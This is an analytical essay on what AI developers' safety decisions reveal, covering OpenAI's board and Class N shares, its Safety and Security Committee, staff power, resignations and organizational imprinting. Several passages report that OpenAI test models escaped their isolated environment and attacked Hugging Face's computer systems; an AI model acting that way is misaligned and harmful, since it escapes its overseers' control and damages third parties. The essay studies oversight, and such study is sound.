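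This episode is probably the best evidence for the structural view. Sam Altman was chief executive throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain why OpenAI dropped its first plan. The attorneys general could demand a different plan in 2025 because OpenAI's founders had chosen the nonprofit form in 2015, when the company had no product to sell. But the same restructuring removed the profit cap, which had also looked like a lasting commitment.

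The recapitalization separated ownership from control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. At the end of 2025, its equity was worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

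In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all $122 billion bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3%. The Foundation kept control of the corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes a special class of shares, Class N, that gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and the power to remove them. The corporation also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that can vote on directors.

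The most important condition requires OpenAI's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. On paper this is much stricter than Delaware's general rule, under which directors of a public benefit corporation weigh profit against the public purpose. But a board might sincerely conclude that releasing a model quickly serves the mission, for instance because a more careless rival would otherwise release one first, and a court would probably defer to it. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security issues.

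Enforcement is also stronger than at most companies, though less so than it first appears. The California attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission. The Foundation also owns far more than the 2% that a shareholder needs to sue over the public purpose, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they would be suing themselves. The two states' documents differ slightly on the 2018 promise. California's requires the corporation to publish the OpenAI Charter, while under Delaware's announcement the corporation will use the charter's principles to carry out the mission.

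### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation exercises its authority over safety mainly through a committee of its board. When OpenAI (2024) announced this Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left it that September (Morris, 2024). The 2025 conditions keep the committee in the nonprofit and give it an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes to a model or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board but can attend all of that board's meetings.

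The committee has used these powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. An outsider can identify the sender more easily from these delays than from a company announcement, because the requests came from a known group of directors. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back. This suggests that the committee has authority, but the executives might have waited anyway. A delay over their objections would have been better evidence that the board was responsible.

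In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit has the final say over releases.

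In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also works on AI standards for the US government, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is a non-voting observer on the corporation's. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he had warned before his appointment of a catastrophic loss of human control and had said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

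### Purposes under financial pressure

All of these rules work through directors, who have careers, friends and, often, business interests. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how a company may lose its social purpose, which they called amoral drift. A bidder offers a good price for the shares and plans to raise profits by dropping the company's scruples. Each small shareholder would prefer the company to stay as it is, but sells because one sale will hardly affect the outcome. Managers who want to keep their jobs foresee this and drop the scruples first. Even without a bidder, directors may do the same because they wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximize the share price.

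The Class N shares protect OpenAI against this form of drift, since a bidder who bought every other share still could not elect a director. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, nonetheless thinks that corporate governance can help only for a transitional period and that governments will then have to take over. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why defences against shareholders may not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic gave large stakes to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who profit from growth and provide something the company cannot do without. They can put pressure on a board without having a vote. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so an employee's $1 million in shares grew to about $2.8 million. Microsoft owned a stake and supplied the computing power,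 and Altman once said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without it.

The 2025 agreement with Microsoft changed this dependence but did not end it. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, as Fortune (2025) reported. Whatever OpenAI's certificate of incorporation says about humanity, the company needs revenue to pay for them.

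Critics often cite OpenAI's changing mission statement as evidence of drift. OpenAI revised it six times in nine years and eventually removed the word "safely", according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 revision cut several sentences down to the single aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. These changes alone are weak evidence, because the 2025 rule on safety decisions is more specific than the word "safely" was. They do show that the people a purpose is supposed to bind may also write it.

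The overlap between the boards is more worrying. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, suggesting that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign's review of the first year. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of companies that buy its products. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delayed models only partly answers this criticism.

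In a paper whose abstract LexBlog reproduced, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. They warn that the only precedent, at Ben & Jerry's, failed. If they are right, a structure might keep the guardians in power even if they stop exercising good judgment about the mission.

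To discourage founders from abandoning a company's social purpose, legal scholars have proposed a low-interest loan that converts into shares if they do, diluting everyone who hoped to gain from the change. An AI company could use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. But few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and fewer still could lend as much as a leading AI developer needs.

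### How appointment rights affect the choice of successors

Defenders of the structural view can accept that directors come and go and still argue that the structure affects who comes next. The earlier calculation about a change of chief executive drew the successor at random from a population in which 30% were safety-minded. A board with a duty to a safety mission should be more likely to choose a safety-minded successor. If it raised that chance to 60%, the chance of a costly signal under the next leader would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, compared with 0.38 for a random successor.

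The board must also replace itself. Suppose a safety-minded board has a 0.9 chance of choosing a safety-minded successor board, while an indifferent one has a chance of 0.3, no better than a random draw. If pₙ is the probability that the nth successor board is safety-minded, then:

pₙ₊₁ = 0.9pₙ + 0.3(1 − pₙ)

Financial pressure might lower the two chances to 0.7 and 0.1. Starting from a safety-minded board, these hypothetical figures give:

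| Successor board | Safety-minded, without pressure | Safety-minded, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Long run | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A disposition can outlast everyone who first held it if there is no pressure to abandon it. Under pressure, the third board is more likely than not to be indifferent, though a signal sent today is still a fair guide to the next board or two. Defenders and critics of OpenAI's structure disagree, in effect, about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

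The appointments of 2026 give some support to each side. In July the Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers, and both men also joined the corporation's board. In September the Foundation added Christiano, who openly doubted the industry's safety, including OpenAI's. The attorneys general had insisted on a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

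That requirement explains why the Foundation needed another separate director, but not why it chose Christiano, since a banker with no interest in AI risk would also have met it. The existing directors may have wanted a critic, in which case the selection is working as its defenders hope. They may instead have wanted a well-known name after the attack on Hugging Face, and the appointment may then have had more to do with the summer's news coverage than with the Foundation's legal duties.

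Selection of this kind also lasts only as long as the appointment rights do. OpenAI's finance chief has told staff that the company will go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the powers attached to the Class N shares will survive. Under California's memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up those shares, so one indifferent board could end the arrangement for all its successors after giving the attorney general 21 days' notice.

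## The view that signals reveal the staff

On this view, a delayed release shows what the workforce will tolerate, whoever is in charge, because researchers are scarce enough to have an effective veto. No board or chief executive can make them stay, whereas a future board could give up the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares.

The staff's veto can work without anybody resigning. Suppose a company would earn $500 million more by releasing a model now than by waiting three months. It has 200 researchers, and losing one costs it $15 million in recruitment and lost time. If the executives expect a fifth of them to leave over an early release, the company stands to lose 40 × $15 million = $600 million, so they wait even if they are indifferent to the safety risk. If they expect only a tenth to leave, the loss is $300 million and they release. Outsiders rarely see the veto in use because they observe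 only a delay and a statement from the chief executive, and the staff may never have voiced a threat to leave.

Safety measures can also let a developer pay its researchers less. In the earlier hypothetical example, delaying a release cost a developer $100 million in sales. If 500 researchers would each accept $200,000 a year less to work for a developer they consider careful, the company recovers that sum within a year. The company is then signalling to applicants, the reverse of Spence's model, and a company indifferent to safety has as much reason to do so as a careful one. Its caution is therefore poor evidence about the executives, but better evidence that many researchers care about safety, because otherwise the delay would not reduce what it has to pay them.

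### How a workforce can outlast its leaders

Employees come and go, so defenders of this view have to explain how a workforce could keep its disposition. The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed one explanation, the attraction-selection-attrition model, in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organizations whose goals and character suit them, managers hire the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over years, these steps make the members of an organization more alike, and Schneider argued that its structure and habits follow from the kind of people in it.

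An AI developer with a cautious reputation would attract applicants who worry about AI risk, and its interviewers, who share that worry, would favour them. Recruits who found the caution tiresome would go elsewhere. A new chief executive who wanted to move faster would inherit several thousand people who had joined and stayed partly because the company was careful.

Schneider and three colleagues tested part of the theory in 1998 with personality scores for about 13,000 managers in 142 organizations, and found that managers in the same organization resembled each other more than chance would predict. But the scores came from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which many psychologists distrust, and a shared personality type is very different from a shared willingness to give up profit.

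Under the theory, the staff are also less independent of the founders than they first seem. Schneider traced an organization's original goals to its founder, whose choices determine who joins first. At Anthropic, where the founders are still in charge, a cautious workforce may simply reflect the founders' disposition. The same process can also make a workforce less cautious. If a company becomes less careful, the people who object are the most likely to leave, and their replacements are less bothered by the change.

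Some moves between AI companies suggest such sorting. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety research at OpenAI until he left in 2024, now works at Anthropic. But Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI.

### Project Maven

The 2018 dispute within Google over Project Maven is the clearest case of staff changing a large company's policy on AI. Under a Pentagon contract that began in 2017, Google supplied software to help analysts pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google said the software only flagged images for human review. Many employees learned of the project in early 2018 and feared that it would help the military choose targets.

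Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and asked him to cancel Project Maven and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. In April 2018 Scott Shane and Daisuke Wakabayashi reported in The New York Times that more than 3,100 people had signed the letter, including dozens of senior engineers. The total later reached about 4,000. In May Kate Conger reported in Gizmodo that about a dozen employees were resigning. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms.

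Google's executives had agreed to the contract and defended it, so their existing disposition does not easily explain their reversal. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The signatories made up less than 5% of a workforce of about 85,000, which suggests that a minority of staff can veto a decision.

The sacrifice was small, however. Google had told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million. Leaked emails suggested that executives hoped for up to $250 million a year, but even that was a small fraction of its parent company's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion. The new principles also left Google free to do other military work.

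The staff's victory did not last. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Pichai was chief executive throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal. A loss of staff bargaining power might explain it, since Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023. But competition in AI had also intensified, and attitudes to defence work had changed across the industry.

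### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or ask their own employers to do anything.

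A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub under the same title had 1,134 signatories on July 28, of whom 267 were anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a comparison by Andrew Trask of that evening's signatures with the number of people on LinkedIn who gave each company as their employer:

| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
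|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high, because the headcount seems to cover little more than its AI division, Google DeepMind, while the signatories came from across the company. Anthropic's signing rate was about three times OpenAI's, which would be expected if safety-minded people tended to choose Anthropic over OpenAI. But Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had signed, which may have encouraged their staff to sign, and people who did not sign may not have seen the statement or may have disliked its wording.

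How much a signature reveals depends on what the signatory risked, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* risked little. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Maven petitioners were about as large a share of their workforce, but they were opposing their own management. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did the three safety researchers whom the company dismissed about two months later, so an observer can learn little about either side of that dispute from their signatures.

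An earlier letter was riskier to sign. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees asked AI companies not to retaliate against critics, for instance by interfering with shares they had already earned. The Hill reported that six of its 13 signatories stayed anonymous. That is 46%, compared with 24% of those who signed the July 2026 statement. Employees seem more willing to give their names when management agrees with them. Still, some of the 2026 signatories evidently saw a risk, since they withheld their names from a statement that their employers would soon support.

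The statement also doesn't make clear what its signatories want. Mowshowitz, who supports it, thinks it was deliberately worded so that people could sign without agreeing on how serious the danger is or whether to slow down yet. The published comments support his reading. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement played down the danger.

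### Resignations

Employees give up more by resigning than by signing a statement. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but justified racing by telling themselves that no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Anthropic was then hoping to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. An employee who leaves at such a time usually gives up any unvested shares, which the company has promised but the employee has not yet earned.

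Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported parts of his account and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that concern rises with seniority. Hubinger and Marks seem at least as worried as many people who resign, so staying is not evidence of indifference. They may stay because they believe they can do more good inside the company or because they value the work and the pay, and an outsider cannot tell which.

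Coxon's resignation is good evidence about Coxon's disposition, but it also removed Coxon from Anthropic. Anyone predicting the company's next decision should therefore account for the departure, perhaps by expecting slightly less caution than before. The effect of one departure is tiny unless others follow. But Coxon urged other researchers to demand different conditions, and if the resignation makes executives fear more departures, it could strengthen the staff's veto.

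Staff who leave may also keep some influence. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If Benton is right, a company full of worried staff can still act in ways that most of them would reject if rivals were not a concern. Outside evaluators can press a company to be careful without depending on it for their jobs, but they see only what it lets them see.

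David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports reported that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's departure matters more to outsiders than most departures do, because they rely on those reports to judge the company. A successor might write reports that look just as careful but have less success getting executives to act on them.

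### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not disclose the specific reasons.

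The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each responds to a different complaint. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and that he tried to follow policies the company was still writing during the investigation. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior managers and directors knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from what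 he shared.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot disclose without exposing more confidential information, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own version. Either way, OpenAI could remove three specialists, including its main link to an outside investigator, while the public was watching its safety work closely. This shows that any veto researchers have is not held individually.

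The dismissals may also make later signals harder to interpret. The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, an OpenAI employee who criticizes the company in public is taking a greater risk than before, so the criticism is stronger evidence of concern, and silence is weaker evidence of contentment. Suppose 30% of researchers are seriously worried, and only worried people speak out. If half of the worried researchers would speak, the chance that a silent researcher is worried is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If fear leaves only a tenth of them willing to speak, the chance is 0.27/0.97, or about 28%, which is so close to the original 30% that an observer learns almost nothing from silence.

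### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, the day the three published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. His essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addresses researchers he trained and others who built on his work. Bengio recalls dismissing warnings about AI for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue work he loved. His experience points to a weakness in Schneider's model, which explains change mainly by who joins and who leaves. People can also change their minds to suit their jobs, so a workforce may become less cautious even if no one leaves.

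If many researchers took Bengio's advice, they would bring about Schneider's third step. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them safety-minded. If half of the 300 leave and the company replaces them from a pool in which 30% are safety-minded, it will have 195 safety-minded researchers (150 who stayed and 45 new hires), and their share will fall from 30% to 19.5%. Cautious people might also avoid a company that their peers had just left, which would lower the share further.

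The case for leaving is that the remaining staff might be unable to build the next model on schedule, or that a mass departure might persuade governments to act. A gradual exit would achieve little of this, because the company could fill each vacancy. The case for staying is the stronger one if researchers can credibly threaten to leave together, since executives have a reason to make concessions only while the threat is outstanding. But the threat will eventually lose credibility if the group never carries it out.

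### Limits of the staff's power

Fast hiring dilutes the people who gave a company its early character. If a share s of the staff is safety-minded, the workforce grows by a proportion g in a year, and a share h of the recruits is safety-minded, then the share a year later, ignoring departures, is:

s′ = (s + gh) / (1 + g)

Suppose 60% of the staff are safety-minded at first, but only 30% of recruits are. If the workforce doubles every year, the safety-minded share falls to 45% after one year, about 38% after two and 34% after three. If it grows by 10% a year, the share is still about 53% after three years.

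OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Based on the LinkedIn figure for July 2026, those 770 people would make up about 7% of the workforce even if all of them had stayed. In Schneider's model, one way to avoid dilution is to recruit people as cautious as the existing staff, so that h equals s. That is hard for a company that hires thousands of people, many of them to sell and support its products. Dilution may be slower among the researchers who could delay an AI model, because research teams need not grow as fast as the rest of the company.

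Employees with large stakes are also superstakeholders, who profit from growth. An engineer with $10 million in company stock loses $100,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 1%. The listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning made the share price especially important to anyone hoping to sell. A listing could later weaken this incentive, because employees who have sold their shares and no longer need a salary can afford to resign over a principle, or simply because they are tired.

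Researchers also disagree with one another, and those who want to move faster can threaten to leave too. If 40 researchers would resign over a reckless release and another 40 over a long delay, the threats roughly cancel out and the executives are free to choose. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how fast it could safely develop AI. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused some of its frontier work after the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Nolan, on August 28 it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, so even if worried staff had won the pause, it was short.

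AI may weaken the staff's position further. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that models were doing more of the work every month, including the design and analysis of experiments. Researchers are easier to replace when models can do much of their work. In the example at the start of this section, losing a researcher cost the company $15 million. If that fell to $5 million, 40 resignations would cost $200 million, and the company would release the model and accept the resignations.

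## The view that signals reveal a lasting trait of the firm

A company can replace its chief executive, its directors and most of its researchers and still behave much as it did before. If an AI developer would have delayed the same model with almost any leaders and staff, the delay reveals a trait of the firm. Because a firm has no mind, such a trait must be something in the firm that leads each new set of people to act like the last. Research on executives is compatible with this view. Wernicke and his co-authors attributed about a third of the variation in companies' social responsibility to conditions that each chief executive had inherited, slightly more than they attributed to the chief executives themselves.

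A firm's disposition could last for at least three reasons. Its members may share an idea of what kind of company they work for, its founders may have set up arrangements that are hard to change, or its reputation may be too valuable for any owner to damage.

### Organizational identity

In their book chapter *Organizational identity*, the organization theorists Albert and Whetten (1985) introduced the idea that an organization's identity is what its members take to be central, distinctive and lasting. They treated identity as an organization's answer to the question "who are we?" Talking About Organizations' *Organizational Identity* explains that "lasting" refers to continuity between the organization's present and its past.

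Most claims AI developers make about safety would fail at least one of these criteria. "We test our models before release" describes every leading developer, so it isn't distinctive. "We have given up revenue for safety since the beginning" could meet all three at Anthropic, provided its staff believe it.

A belief of this kind can influence release decisions because the right choice is seldom clear. When nobody can calculate the risk of a new model, managers may fall back on what a company like theirs would do. The story of the 2022 Claude delay gives Anthropic's managers a precedent, and anyone who wants to rush has to explain to colleagues why the company should act out of character. New employees learn the story too, so the precedent can still guide decisions after the people who made the original choice have left.

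Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, describe an organization's identity as the features that relevant audiences, inside and outside it, take for granted and punish it for lacking. In an example they borrow from earlier research on why organizations resist change, a university changes its textbooks all the time but would find it extremely hard to switch from the liberal arts to vocational training, because the curriculum is central to what people think the university is. On this theory, a safety disposition will last if members and outsiders see it as part of the company's mission, and may disappear quite easily if they see it as one policy among many.

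The employees who objected to Project Maven argued from Google's identity. Their letter to Sundar Pichai cited the company's unique history and its motto, "Don't Be Evil", as reasons not to do what Microsoft and Amazon were doing. This argument covers all three of Albert and Whetten's criteria, and it helped to end the contract. Google still dropped its pledge on weapons seven years later.

Cases like this one support a well-known criticism of the theory. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational Identity, Image and Adaptive Instability*, argued that identity is "relatively fluid and unstable". Identity seems to endure because members keep using the same labels for their organization, but the meanings of those labels change, partly in response to how outsiders see the organization. Gioia and his co-authors thought this was useful, because an organization can adapt without its members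 feeling that they have abandoned what they stood for.

OpenAI's name is a good example. The company's 2015 purpose clause included releasing technology as open source when applicable, and many people understood "open" to mean that. Within weeks of the founding, however, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed the other founders that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI need not share the science. The company has kept the name while selling access to models whose workings it mostly keeps secret.

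The meaning of "safety" could change in the same way. It might at first mean holding back a model until a competitor has released something similar, and later mean releasing first, with better safeguards than the competitor would use. Employees could sincerely believe throughout that theirs was the careful company. An observer who wants to know whether a disposition has lasted should therefore ask what the company refuses to do in the name of safety. If it now takes a profitable action it would once have refused on those grounds, the continuity is mostly in the wording.

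A label with a flexible meaning can still constrain managers somewhat. To reinterpret it, they have to persuade the people who joined because of the old meaning, which takes time. The theory is hard to test, though, because researchers have struggled to measure identity, and organizations sometimes act against the identity their members profess.

### What founders leave behind

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe suggested in 1965 that organizations retain features of the period in which they were founded. Founders build with the skills, laws and ideas available to them, and what they build often outlasts those conditions. One of his examples was the urban construction industry, which still relied on specialized crafts and subcontractors, an arrangement that developed in European cities before the industrial revolution. Such features may persist because they still work, because people come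 to benefit from keeping them, or because the organization faces too little competition to have to change.

Researchers now call this imprinting. The best evidence on young technology companies comes from a Stanford project, begun in the 1990s, that studied Silicon Valley firms with at least ten employees, most of them no more than ten years old. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used the project's data to examine what happened when a firm abandoned its founder's ideas about how to employ people.

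The researchers asked each founder whether he or she had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when starting the company, and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. They classified the answers on three dimensions:

- what was supposed to keep people at the company (affection for it, interesting work or money)
- how managers chose recruits (for their skills, their long-term potential or their fit with the culture)
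- what kept the work under control (colleagues, professional standards, formal procedures or the boss)

The founders' answers could combine in 36 ways, but most were close to one of five combinations. In the most common, the "engineering" model, people were hired for their skills, stayed for interesting work and answered mainly to their colleagues. In the "commitment" model, founders hired people who would fit in and wanted them to feel something like love for the company.

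Of the 173 firms in the study, 101 supplied usable figures on staff turnover for 1991 to 1995. On average, about 13% of employees left each year. Turnover was higher the more dimensions of the founder's model a firm had changed. The simplest equation in the study implies annual turnover of about 7% at a firm that had changed nothing, 11% after a change on one dimension, 15% after two and 21% after all three. The relationship remained after Baron and his co-authors allowed for the firm's age, size, growth, industry and financing.

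Much of the extra turnover seems to have been among long-serving employees. Firms that had changed the model had fewer employees with at least five years' service than otherwise similar firms, and more who had joined in the previous six months. This fits the idea that early employees had an unwritten agreement with the founder and left when the company broke it. Turnover also seems to have risen most when the first chief executive changed the model and stayed in charge. A new chief executive was also associated with higher turnover, mostly because new chief executives tended to change the model.

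In a later study, Hannan and his co-authors followed the firms until June 2001 to see which survived. They separated firms that had changed the model from firms that had brought in a chief executive from outside. The last column of the table covers only the 42 firms that listed their shares during the study.

| What had changed since the founding | Firms | Risk of failure, compared with no change | Monthly growth in market value, compared with no change |
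|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63 | 1 | Same |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 (not significant) | 1% lower (not significant) |
| Employment model only | 33 | 3.3 | 5% lower |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 | 3% lower |

Changing the model roughly tripled the risk of failure, while bringing in an outside chief executive who kept the model made no appreciable difference. There were only 28 failures, so these estimates are imprecise. The effect on market value also looks too large to take literally, since a difference of 5% a month would make one company nearly six times as valuable as the other after three years. But the pattern is what you would expect if the founder's model belonged to the firm and people relied on it.

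Neither study can prove that the change of model caused the damage. The researchers did not know exactly when each firm had changed, and founders were recalling what they had thought years before. Baron and his co-authors called their findings suggestive. A company in trouble might change everything at once, although the link between changing models and turnover remained when they controlled for large layoffs, financial turmoil and changes among executives.

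A more important limitation is that the studies measured ideas about employment, not whether a founder's willingness to give up profit had survived. The two may be connected at an AI developer that recruited its first researchers by promising to be careful, because the promise is part of what the researchers think they agreed to. If so, the findings suggest that breaking the promise would drive out senior people in particular, and that they might be angriest if the founders who made it broke it themselves.

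Many firms changed their employment model despite the serious drawbacks of doing so. In the table, 42 of the 60 firms that had hired an outside chief executive had also changed the model. In the turnover study, 57% of the firms still led by a founder had kept the founder's model on all three dimensions, compared with 23% of the firms led by someone else. New leaders could evidently override the founder's imprint, and usually did to some extent. The imprint looks stronger on a looser test, since about 60% of the firms led by a non-founder had changed at most one dimension.

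These figures can stand in for the missing ones on safety. As given earlier, a firm whose disposition has survived has a 0.8 chance of sending a costly signal on the next suitable occasion, and a firm that depends on a randomly chosen successor has a 0.38 chance. If a safety disposition survived a change of leader as often as a complete employment model did, the chance would be 0.23 × 0.8 + 0.77 × 0.38, or about 0.48. If it survived as often as most of a model did, the chance would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.38, or about 0.63. A founder's imprint would therefore be a reason to expect more caution under a successor than if there were no imprint, but less than under the founder.

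### Reputation as an asset that owners can sell

An owner who cares nothing about safety may still protect a reputation for it, because the reputation earns money. But an owner who is about to leave has less reason to protect it, since the later earnings will go to someone else. The economist David Kreps proposed a solution to this problem in *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990).

In Kreps's model, a customer decides whether to trust a seller, who can then honour or abuse that trust. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) illustrate the model with simple payoffs. Both get 0 if the customer stays away, and both get 1 if the seller honours the trust. If the seller abuses it, the seller gets 2 and the customer loses 1. A seller who meets the customer only once will abuse the trust, so a sensible customer stays away. If they meet repeatedly, and one abuse ends the customer's trust for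 good, the seller has to weigh gaining an extra 1 today against losing 1 on every later occasion.

The same comparison applies to a company that could make a one-off gain, G, by abandoning its restraint. Suppose that doing so destroys a reputation worth v in every later year. Let d be the discount factor, which is the value today of one dollar due in a year's time. The company would lose:

v(d + d² + d³ + …) = v × d/(1 − d)

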